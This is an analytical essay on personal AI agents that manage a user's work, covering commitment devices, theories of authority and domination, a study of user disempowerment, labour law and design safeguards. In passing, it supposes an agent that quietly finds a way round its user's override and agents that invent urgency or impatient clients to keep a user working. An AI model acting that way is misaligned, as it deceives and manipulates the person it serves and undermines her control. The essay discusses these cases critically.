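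Bad luck can't easily explain this. If illness or lost work had caused most of the defaults, savers would probably have dropped out at many different points, but most either stopped at once or completed the plan. John suggests that the penalties people chose were too small to overcome their lack of self-control. People who seemed more aware of that weakness were less likely to open an account, but those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. If the same holds for personal agents, strict agents will attract many of the people who are worst at choosing their own penalties.

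A contract to stop smoking, also in the Philippines, had a similarly mixed result. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman describe an account into which smokers paid money for six months. They got it back only if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. For every 100 smokers who got the offer, 11 signed up and about seven of those lost their deposits. But in a surprise test a year after the start, three to six more people in every 100 passed than in a group without the offer. Some of those who lost their deposits also said they had smoked less. (Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.)

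*Do You Know Your Future Self?*, by Branch and Mosenkis, reports that in most studies of commitment devices, more than half of the people who sign up fail to follow through. The Mysore workers are the main exception, since they met their own targets 97% of the time. Branch and Mosenkis think these workers used targets to hold themselves to a minimum and avoid going home early, rather than to achieve more than before. If so, a target of 1,500 words, which the translator already averages, would suit her better than one that rises by 5% a week.

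The savers' main problem was predicting their own behaviour, and a personal agent could help with that. Suppose the translator asks for a 2,000-word target with a fine of 20 euros a day. If she has reached 2,000 on only six of the last twenty working days, the agent can tell her that she would have paid 280 euros. The fine might have made her work harder on some of those days, but she would at least know what she was risking. A provider that kept the fines would have a reason not to tell her.

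### Seventeen recommendations at midnight

All these devices depend on something outside the person, such as a bank or an employer, to enforce the earlier decision. A personal agent normally follows the latest instruction, even when it contradicts the earlier decision. Schrage explores this problem in his August 2026 working paper.

Schrage's example is a chief financial officer with an earnings call the next day. Past midnight, the executive works through 17 recommendations from AI agents, approves nearly all of them and goes to bed. Schrage asks which self made those decisions, the one that set the company's priorities for the quarter or the exhausted one that wanted an empty queue.

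Economists have traditionally worried that an agent might be disloyal to its principal, but Schrage worries that a completely loyal agent can still serve the wrong self, because it obeys whichever self is typing. The translator's agent has the same problem when she tells it at four o'clock to forget the last 300 words.

Schrage's main remedy is a charter of standing rules that the user writes in advance. It lists what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. In his sample charter for the executive, the agent may not assume that the latest instruction overrides earlier commitments. If the two conflict, the agent must show the executive the earlier commitment, the proposed action and the likely cost. It then asks which has changed: an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off. The executive can still reverse any earlier decision.

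In another example, the executive has told an agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, but at eleven one night tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and brings it to the executive's attention instead of obeying or refusing. Schrage doesn't explain what happens to the renewal in the meantime. Holding it back would enforce the earlier instruction for the night, while letting it through would follow the later one and leave a record of the conflict.

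He also proposes ways to measure how much people are deciding for themselves. The simplest is the deference rate, the share of an agent's recommendations that the user accepts unchanged. For *n* recommendations and *r* revisions, it is

(*n* − *r*)/*n*

An executive who revises one of 17 has a deference rate of 16/17, or about 94%. Schrage accepts that an expert who rightly trusts a good agent and someone who has stopped paying attention could have the same rate.

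Two further measures are "commitment drift", the gap between what a user planned and what happened, and "net drift", the gap between what the agent first suggested and what happened. If the translator changes the agent's plan for her week but ends up following the agent's original version, net drift is zero, even though she had decided against that version. These measures could alert her to a change she hadn't noticed, but they can't show whether it was for the better.

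In the most unusual proposal, "Reflective Escrow", the agent finishes a task but withholds the result until the user revises the original request. The revision must change one of the same four things, not just the wording. Schrage would use this only for decisions with serious consequences.

The translator turned down the literary magazine's short story on her agent's advice. It might have helped if the agent had held the refusal until she revised her request. She might have written, "Get my income to 4,000 euros a month, but leave room for fiction." But a user whose first request was right has nothing to revise and must invent a change to get her own work released. A tired executive could also type any plausible change to get to bed, in which case the requirement would only make the approval queue take longer to clear.

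The paper has no data on this. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Schrage is a fellow, describes his approach as theoretical, and he writes that he borrows game theory's vocabulary but not its mathematics. He predicts that over the next decade some people will use agents to avoid deliberating, while others will use them to examine their decisions. He expects the first group to report rising satisfaction and productivity, so neither measure could show that they were worse off.

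The main objection, which Schrage raises himself, is that people do not want this. Many disliked having one self measured, and they will probably like having several measured even less. Constantly deliberating about which self should act could also weaken their control over their lives and crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes much of life worthwhile. They might be relieved to have an agent that simply does its tasks.

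He replies that most decisions don't need this apparatus. But for strategic decisions, professional judgement and long-term commitments, he thinks the alternative is to leave the choice to defaults that serve somebody else's aims. This is a fair answer for an executive approving large contracts, but it is less helpful to the translator because nearly all her decisions are small. Moving one lunch with a friend is trivial, but if she does it every week she may lose the friend, and no single request would seem important enough for the agent to hold back.

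### When a changed mind should count

A charter favours the user's earlier self, and it is not obvious that the earlier self should take priority. Schrage doesn't think any self is naturally in charge. He thinks a charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, as an explicit commitment, away from immediate temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by the results.

The savers in the Philippines met most of these conditions. They drew up their plans at home, for a purpose they had chosen, months before they needed the money. Yet more than half of those who made the plan binding defaulted. A visiting marketer may have rushed some of them. But distance from temptation can also make people worse at judging a plan, because it is easy to promise effort they don't have to make yet.

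The later self may also know more. Kaur and colleagues found that workers chose targets about equally often the evening before work and on the morning itself. They had expected workers to choose them more often the evening before, when the effort and the temptation to avoid it were further away. One likely reason for the result is that by morning workers knew how long their commute had taken and whether the computer network was slow, which they could only guess the evening before. When there was less of this uncertainty, they did choose targets more often the evening before.

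The later self also isn't always the weaker one. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy points out that competing selves can both have legitimate aims, such as generosity and discipline. The translator wants to keep lunch with her friend because she values the friendship, not because she is giving in to temptation as a smoker does. She may not have been thinking about the friendship when she set an income target in the first week.

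Based on the model with *β*, one way to tell a change of mind from a moment of weakness is to ask the translator about a day that is still some way off. If she wants to stop at 1,700 words today but still wants a target of 2,000 next Thursday, she may just be avoiding immediate effort. If she also wants 1,700 next Thursday, that explanation fails, because the work and the pay are both in the future and *β* no longer makes stopping more attractive. Beeminder applies the same idea by making users wait seven days before a goal gets easier.

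The test can go wrong in both directions. A migraine is a good reason to stop today, but not to lower next week's target. Someone miserable on a Monday may want to lower all her targets, then regret it by Wednesday. An agent that knows about the migraine can make an exception, but it can't easily tell whether a bad mood will pass.

A change in what she wants is the hardest kind to judge. Schrage warns that an agent which serves a fixed picture of its user's preferences can stop her from becoming a different person. Suppose that after a year the translator decides she would rather translate fiction for less money. Her rent, rates and clients haven't changed, so an agent looking for new facts would find none and might treat the decision as drift. She has learned something about herself, but the agent's only evidence of this is that she says so.

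## Does consent keep the user in charge?

The translator doesn't have to convince her agent that she would rather translate fiction. She can give it a new instruction, or she can delete it. Many people would say this settles the whole question. Their argument has three premises:

1. The user chose the agent.
2. She can change its instructions or leave it at any time.
3. Whoever can do both is in charge.

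So no personal agent manages its principal.

The second premise is false for an agent that locks the phone or charges the user for changing a rule. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent like the translator's, which has no locks or fines.

### Choosing the agent

The translator chose an agent and an income goal, but not the word count or the messages at half past eight, which the agent introduced later. Agreeing to use software may not mean agreeing to everything it later does, and an experiment with games at work suggests that this difference matters to people.

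Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, studied salespeople at a young technology company that marketed discounted deals from local businesses. Professional designers built a basketball game around their work. A sale to someone who had already contacted the company was a "layup", and a sale from a cold call was a "jump shot", worth more points. Large screens showed the score, and the winning team got champagne after 18 days. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a second group saw only a leaderboard, and a third had neither the game nor a leaderboard. The researchers emailed 448 salespeople, and 242 were studied, according to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*.

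Managers had imposed the game on the salespeople. Those who embraced it felt better about their work than the group without a game, while those who resisted it felt worse. "Games like that are annoying," one sales representative complained. Sales did not rise among those who embraced the game, and they fell slightly among those who resisted it. Winning made little difference to people's attitudes.

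Mollick and Rothbard measured consent with a survey, so some people may have rejected the game because they already disliked their jobs. A follow-up with about 150 students tested choice more directly. Everyone had to play a game with the same rules, but they could choose a farming theme or one with orcs and wizards. Students who were given the theme they had not chosen reported paying less attention.

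These results support the first premise in one respect, because people found the same game pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether they had accepted it. But the students had no say over the rules or whether to play, and choosing the decoration still made them more willing. An agent that lets its user pick its name and voice might make her more willing to accept a target in the same way. The salespeople who enjoyed the game were also still playing by their managers' rules, like ride-hailing drivers who choose all day among the options on a screen.

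A defender of the argument can reply that nobody agrees to every detail in advance. Someone who hires a trainer hasn't seen next month's exercises, but consents to them by turning up and not objecting. The translator likewise approved every letter and could have refused the word count. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her original choice much less important than her continuing freedom to say no. The second premise is about that freedom.

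### Leaving it

A user can find it hard to stop using an agent even if the off switch always works. In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) studied professionals who used mobile email devices. The professionals could work anywhere, any time, which they saw as evidence of their autonomy. In the short term they gained flexibility, peace of mind and control over their communications. But colleagues and clients came to expect them to be available, so they used the devices more, found it harder to disconnect, and ended up working everywhere, all the time.

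Kolb (2013), who summarised the research in a blog post, notes that the people studied did not feel frustrated or trapped. If so, a user's sense of freedom is weak evidence that she could easily stop.

The translator's agent can draft a reply to a publisher within a minute, even at ten in the evening. After a year, her clients may expect this speed, and she will seem slow if she goes back to answering email once a day. If other translators have agents too, she could switch to a different agent but might struggle to work without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a similar complaint that American labour reformers made about employers in the nineteenth century. A worker could leave any particular boss, but he had to work for some boss to earn a living, because other people owned the land and tools.

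The premise was that the translator can leave at any time, and leaving is harder for her whoever is responsible for the pressure. The blame may belong to people rather than the agent. Mazmanian and her colleagues trace the paradox to a tension between the professionals' wish for autonomy and their commitment to colleagues and clients, and the professionals' devices set no targets. On this view, the translator's clients are making the demands, as they always did, and the agent only passes them on.

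The agent's memory adds to the cost. A new agent would have to learn which clients she will work for at a discount and which ones pay late. Suppose that replacing the old one would cost her *C* euros in time and lost work, and that she looks *T* months ahead. She will then put up with an agent that is worse for her than its best rival by up to

*C*/*T* euros a month

If leaving costs 1,200 euros and she looks two years ahead, the cost works out to 50 euros a month. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the political theorist Frank Lovett argued that someone who can easily find an equally good job depends too little on her employer for him to dominate her. The same should be true of a user and her agent, so the second premise is close to true while *C* is small and becomes less true as *C* grows.

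A user who stays with an agent out of habit doesn't weigh the cost of leaving, because they never think about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, suggest that people could get used to AI assistants so gradually that they notice the costs only after they have become dependent. This is a conjecture, since their study did not follow individuals over time.

They worry less about lost skills. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off if they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. If the translator forgets how to write to publishers, leaving the agent becomes harder, but she can still tell whether she wants to. If she gets out of practice at deciding which jobs are worth taking, she may no longer be able to judge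 whether the agent is helping her.

### Final say and daily direction

People can be managed by someone they are free to dismiss. A musician can usually sack her manager, but until she does, he decides which concerts she plays and tells her when to be at the airport. Similarly, a chief executive runs the company even though the board can dismiss him. So the third premise may be true without supporting the conclusion.

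Being "in charge" can mean having authority in fact or having it by right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction for governments, which have authority in fact when people generally obey them and many think they should. The translator has the right to direct her agent, but on most mornings she does what it tells her.

The defender can answer that the musician is still the boss, because her manager works for her and only for as long as she wants. This is correct under the four conditions for role reversal, since a user who can easily change the terms or stop has not switched roles with the agent. But this conclusion is weaker than the one the argument was meant to establish. It shows that the translator has the final say, but not whether that is enough.

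Three accounts of authority and freedom give different answers, and an example helps show how they differ. Suppose the translator replaces her agent with a much better one, which acts only for her good and is nearly always right. In two years she has never overridden it.

### When the agent knows better

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour wants to avoid the rocks, and she is more likely to do so if she follows the local pilot's instructions. She should let those instructions replace her own judgement about the course, because weighing them against her own guesses would bring back the mistakes the pilot was there to prevent.

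The translator already has reasons to pay her rent, keep her clients, see her friend and translate things she enjoys. Her first agent probably serves the first two better than she would, because it is good at chasing invoices and working out delivery dates. But it judged the short story only by its fee, so it gave her worse advice than she could have given herself. On Raz's account, the agent has some authority over her invoices but none over her lunches.

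*Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* points out that doing better by following somebody is only part of Raz's account. He also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The choice of friends is probably one such matter, and the choice of books to spend a year translating may be another.

By definition, the flawless agent does better than she would. But Placani writes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz also requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A user who has never overridden her agent has little evidence for such a belief, because she knows how her weeks went but not how they would have gone if she had planned them. She could learn more by planning one week in four herself and comparing the results.

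Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A neighbour brilliant with money may give the translator excellent advice, but this does not entitle him to order her to save. If Darwall is right, even the flawless agent can only advise her unless something else, such as her consent, gives it the standing to demand 2,000 words.

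Raz's account gives little support to the argument that consent keeps the user in charge. Under that account, an agent could be in charge of part of its user's life, and the user may be right to let it.

### The kindly doorkeeper

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, would worry even about the flawless agent. For him, people are free when they are not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. He imagines somebody facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. She can walk through the door she wants only because the doorkeeper lets her. Roman republicans likewise thought a slave with a kindly master was unfree. Pettit's modern examples include an employee whose boss may fire her at will, even if he never would.

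*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, quotes Pettit's earlier definition. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it.

On this account, a restriction is harmless if the person it restricts keeps control of it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, recounts Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend does not dominate the drinker by keeping that promise, but he would if he imposed the same delay on his own initiative because he was worried about the drinker's health. Beeminder's seven-day wait resembles the promise as long as users know about it when they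 sign up.

The translator's first agent does what she last told it, so it isn't a doorkeeper. To that extent Pettit agrees with the consent argument. But the agent also sorts her messages and describes her options, and she would struggle to notice if it misrepresented one. The company that runs it can change its behaviour, its price or what it remembers, and she has almost no say in that.

Pettit's followers generally hold that only something with beliefs and intentions can dominate anyone. Others disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "algo-bosses", which set workloads in some warehouses and make decisions that workers typically cannot contest. This dispute matters less for personal agents, because a company runs each of them.

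Whether the flawless agent dominates the translator depends on what it would do if she overrode it. It does not dominate her if it would obey at once, even though she never tries to override it, but it does if it would quietly find a way round her instruction, even though it has never needed to. The two versions would have behaved identically for two years, so she cannot tell from experience which one she has.

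Pettit also offers a practical sign, the eyeball test. Free people can look others in the eye without reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power. A user can apply a similar test to her agent by asking herself whether she has started to placate it. If the translator hides 400 words on a good day so that Monday's target won't rise, she is behaving a little like an employee with an unpredictable boss. The behaviour alone proves nothing, because she may have forgotten that she can change the target.

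Critics think Pettit's standard of freedom is too demanding. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him without another's help. All three are kind, but any two could change their minds and join forces, so by Pettit's standard the slave is still dominated. Everybody who lives among other people is in a similar position, and Simpson concludes that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. Moen describes a rival view on which people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing. On that view, the translator would lose no freedom until the company or the agent actually prevented her from doing something.

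One answer to such worries is to treat domination as a matter of degree, measured by what somebody can do without risking a penalty. A provider that could lose a lawsuit or half its customers by tampering with agents has less unchecked power than one that could tamper with them unnoticed.

### What she would stand behind

On the third account, most associated with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, the translator is in charge if, after thinking it over, she would endorse the way she is living. It doesn't matter much who suggested the plan or who could interfere with it. She likes having her mornings free of calls, so that part of the plan is hers, although the agent thought of it. But she approved the refusal to the literary magazine because the arithmetic was correct, and she might well disown it on reflection.

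A user can therefore approve an action, or recognise it as one she could have taken, without endorsing it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses assistants that anticipate what people are about to do and do it first. It suggests that users should be able to recognise an assistant's actions as things they would or could have done themselves. The translator could certainly have written that polite refusal, so it would pass this test. The test would catch an agent that did something wildly out of character, but it would miss one that always brought out the same side of her.

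This account is the most favorable to the flawless agent. If the translator looks back on two years of its plans and is glad of them, she has been living her own life, even if she never changed a word. But the agent may have taught her to be glad. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that people would impair the autonomy of future AI systems by shaping their desires to make them willing servants. An agent could impair its user's autonomy in the same way, by shaping her desires to fit its plans. Pettit borrows a related objection from Isaiah Berlin, that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like prison.

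An agent could have this effect without intending to manipulate. Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, warns that personalised AI advisers may turn social injustices into challenges for the individual. The translator earns ten cents a word. When she was afraid to ask for more, her agent stopped discussing the rate and gave her a daily target. After two years she may think she is slow, when she could as easily have concluded that publishers pay too little.

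A common fix is to count her endorsement only if she would still give it after learning how she came to it. If she found out that the agent had dropped the subject of rates in the second week, she might see her targets differently. But this test is demanding, and hardly anyone knows where all their values came from. People also pick up tastes from parents and friends and are still in charge of their lives.

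### People who ask for orders

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how often people hand their judgement to an AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that let them study patterns without reading anyone's messages. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then gave each remaining conversation three ratings, from "none" to "severe", for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgement and take over actions that express her values.

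The study's definition of disempowerment is close to the endorsement account. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements and actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower every patient, because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but most patients come to no harm from it.

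Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. A personal agent that handles both its user's friendships and her invoices would be working in both areas.

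Some users called Claude "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions, and wanted it to "command", "discipline" or "punish" them. This covered their daily routines, relationships and money, and some of it was role-play. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role users gave the AI, and the most common was expert or mentor. The second most common was servant, with the user as master. The researchers were looking for the reverse, so this shows that the classifier made mistakes.

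Sharma and colleagues argue that deference is not always harmful. They note that children rightly defer to their parents, and that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. They are concerned about deference that leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that are not truly their own. They add that the risk is greater when people have not given informed consent.

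Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales. People who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers think the result may reflect short-term preferences that conflict with people's long-term interests, or a lasting human wish to defer. Either way, a company can't use high ratings as evidence that its users are still in charge.

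The study looked at single conversations with a chatbot that only replies to users. It provides little evidence about months spent with an agent that sends the first message, where memory and habit would have more time to have an effect. But it does include a few people whose consent did little to keep them in charge. In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, the researchers found signs that somebody had acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They had chosen the chatbot, could have closed it and had pressed "send" themselves, but many said afterwards that the words had not felt like their own.

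## Rules and design features that protect the user

Legislators wrote labour law for people who have a boss. Under it, a courier or a warehouse picker has several defences against software that overworks them. The translator has hardly any, because she pressed "send" herself and has no boss to complain about.

### What workers can demand

The most detailed rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to "digital labour platforms", which are companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

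A platform must tell the people who work through it what its systems monitor, the main factors in its automated decisions, and how much each factor counts. It must do so by their first working day, before any change that affects how they work, and whenever they ask. Without this information, a rule can go unnoticed for years. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

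Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision and a review of serious ones, and the platform must reply within two weeks. It must also employ enough people with the authority to overrule the software.

Platforms are not allowed to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data about the worker while he is neither working nor offering to work. The translator's agent reads her private messages and follows her calendar all weekend, and it would be much less useful without that access.

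Most of these rights extend to the self-employed, but the ban most relevant to overwork covers only people in an employment relationship. The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure" on workers or endangers their physical or mental health. The articles don't define undue pressure. Employment status is now easier to claim, because the law presumes that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls them, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

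Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting all this into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has made it law, but regulators can sometimes act without such a law. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber 825 million euros for removing drivers through automated systems.

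American quota laws are narrower. California's law, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. A target counts as a quota only if the employee "may suffer an adverse employment action" for missing it. Employers must describe each quota in writing. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, employers may not enforce a quota that leaves no time for meals, rest breaks or using the toilet, including the walk there. Workers who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks can demand the last 90 days of their own work-speed data.

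Suppose a picker has 480 paid minutes and needs 30 seconds for each item. Two ten-minute breaks and ten minutes for the toilet leave 450 minutes, enough for 900 items. A quota of 950 would be unlawful because she could meet it only by skipping breaks. A quota of 890 would be lawful unless it broke a separate safety rule, even if she went home exhausted every day, because the law does little to limit her speed between breaks.

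New York's version took effect in June 2023. It bars employers from disciplining workers solely for missing a quota that the employer did not disclose or that leaves no time for proper breaks, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect* (2023). The law's definition of an employee, in New York State's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 780*, excludes drivers and couriers. Other states have copied the idea, most recently Rhode Island, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*.

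The International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026 after two rounds of talks. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. Negotiators ran out of time to finish the recommendation meant to give governments more detailed guidance.

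Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), governments must make platforms tell workers, before they start work, about automated systems. Workers can also request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and a review if the platform withholds their pay or closes their account. The treaty has no direct counterpart to the EU's ban on undue pressure. It comes into force twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind any country before June 2027, and it will bind only those that ratify it.

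### Three people with agents

All these laws place duties on someone other than the worker. The translator has clients, but none directs her day, and her agent's provider employs nobody on her behalf. Her 2,000-word target is not a quota under California law because nobody can discipline her for missing it.

Her best chance would be to argue that the provider is a labour platform, since its software finds her clients, plans her hours and monitors her output. The EU definition probably excludes the provider, because organising paid work must be a "necessary and essential component" of a platform's service, and a general assistant would still be useful to a retired person. The ILO's definition is broader and includes companies that only facilitate paid work. A provider that sold an agent mainly as a way to get freelance jobs would come closer to meeting both definitions, but no court seems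 to have considered the question.

An employee whose company supplies the agent is much better protected. Her employer has a general duty to protect her health, and EU law entitles her to eleven consecutive hours of rest a day. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with other information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

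The user's legal protection against being managed by software is still patchy. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision may fall outside the rule if a supervisor looks at the software's recommendation and follows it. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but doesn't give every worker the right to challenge them and have them reviewed.

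Most of these safeguards also apply only after a serious decision, such as a dismissal. If the assistant suggests finishing a report at seven in the evening and she agrees, there is no decision for her to appeal. Rules on working hours help her more here, because they limit how long she works regardless of who asked her to. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* reports that the Commission is consulting unions and employers about further measures on a right to disconnect.

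The third case is a courier who gives his own agent access to a delivery app and tells it to accept every trip that pays at least six euros. Around noon it accepts four in a row, and he rides too fast to deliver them on time. The platform must explain its automated decisions to him, and only a person may close his account if he delivers late. But the platform can argue that he accepted the trips, because his agent acted for him. The ban on undue pressure applies to the platform's systems, but much of the pressure on him came from his own agent.

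The courier would have a stronger case if the platform had supplied the agent, because the agent would be part of the automated system that organises his assignments and the platform would be responsible for it. A platform may therefore prefer couriers to use their own agents. It might also cite a courier's agent as evidence that he runs an independent business. Under the directive, courts must look at how the work is actually done, so they would have to decide whether the agent gives him more choice or only accepts the platform's terms faster.

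Wolters Kluwer argues that workers need explanations and human review because software has power over their livelihoods, whether or not a platform is involved. The article discusses conventional workplaces, but its reasoning could extend to a freelancer who gets most of her work through one agent. It would apply only weakly to someone whose agent plans her exercise. The article also cites the labour lawyer David Cabrelli's argument that labour law has several justifications, so a similar vulnerability doesn't necessarily justify the same rules.

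### Laws that need no employer

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, and the ban protects people whether or not they have an employer. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend to distort her behaviour, as long as the system had that effect.

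The translator's eleven o'clock message would pass easily, because she really is 300 words behind and moving a lunch to Thursday is not significant harm. An agent that invented impatient clients to keep her working every night until she fell ill might well break the law. An agent that told her only true things, but chose the moments when she was most anxious, would fall between these two cases. It could harm her gradually, and she would have trouble proving that any one message had changed her decision.

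Consumer law doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that distort an average consumer's decisions about a product, which could cover an agent that makes its user feel guilty for cancelling. But a consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, and the translator may not qualify because she got her agent in order to earn more. The same pressure to renew a subscription could therefore be unlawful if the agent helps someone with his running, but fall outside consumer law if it helps a freelancer with her work. The translator also has no employer against whom she could invoke labour law.

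Data-protection law applies regardless of that distinction. Under the GDPR, she can ask the provider for a copy of her personal data, object to some uses of it, and withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. These rights limit what the provider does with her word counts but not the target, which she can change anyway.

Some legal scholars want to go further. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed requiring companies to act in the best interests of the people whose data they hold, roughly as a lawyer must for a client. Lina Khan and David Pozen had already criticised a related idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company whose profits depend on exploiting its users' data can't be loyal to both users and shareholders, and that such a duty might distract from reforming the business model.

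A duty of loyalty would suit personal agents better than social networks, because people already expect an agent to act for them. It would forbid an agent from favouring a shop that pays its provider a commission, or from keeping its user busy so that she renews her subscription. It would do less to prevent overwork, because the translator's agent was loyal when it told her to refuse the short story. To help her, the duty would have to cover all her interests, including those she left out of her instruction. A court would then have to decide whether 2,000 words a day was good for her, and she might not want a court or her agent to decide that.

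### What developers promise

Developers already ask their models to make such judgements. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its description of intended model behaviour around five values, including human agency. Under this description, the models should serve what people value, and treat people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of that.

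The word "ordinarily" could matter a great deal to the translator. If her income goal is only evidence of what she values, an agent that sees her postpone the same friend three times has evidence pointing the other way, and should ask her about it. But the agent could also go too far and decide for her how many friends she needs.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses reliance more directly. Its test is whether users would endorse their reliance on the model if they thought about it. Someone who requests a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

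One of its rules would help the employee who uses a company assistant. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not make it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats. An employer could therefore have the assistant remind her of a deadline, but could not have it invent one.

Users can't legally enforce these promises, and either company can rewrite its document. The companies also have a commercial reason to interpret the promises loosely, since Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Still, outsiders can test whether an agent follows a written rule. They could give it a fictional user who keeps meeting her target while her messages get shorter and she stops having lunch, then count how often the agent asks whether she wants to keep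 the target.

### Design features and what they cost

A provider could also build the protection into the product so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Each feature below weakens at least one of the four conditions for role reversal.

| Feature | What it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that expire | The agent's power to set targets | The user must keep renewing the useful ones |
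| A cap on requests | The agent's power to set the pace | Some work stops |
| Rest periods | The agent's power to set the pace | An urgent message may wait until morning |
| Visible reasons | The difficulty of changing the terms | There is more to read |
| Cheap override | The penalty for deviating and the difficulty of changing the terms | A commitment may fail when she needs it |
| Portable data | The difficulty of leaving | Other people's messages move too |

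None of these protections stops the agent from monitoring its user. To stop it, she would have to hide or delete the count. Etkin's experiments suggest that she would then enjoy some activities more but do less of them.

**Expiring targets.** A target could lapse after a month unless the user renews it. If it instead renewed automatically unless she objected, she might still have it three years later. The closest evidence on expiring targets comes from the data-entry workers in Mysore, who met nearly all of the one-day targets they chose. The experiment didn't compare daily targets with longer ones, so it shows only that short-lived targets can work.

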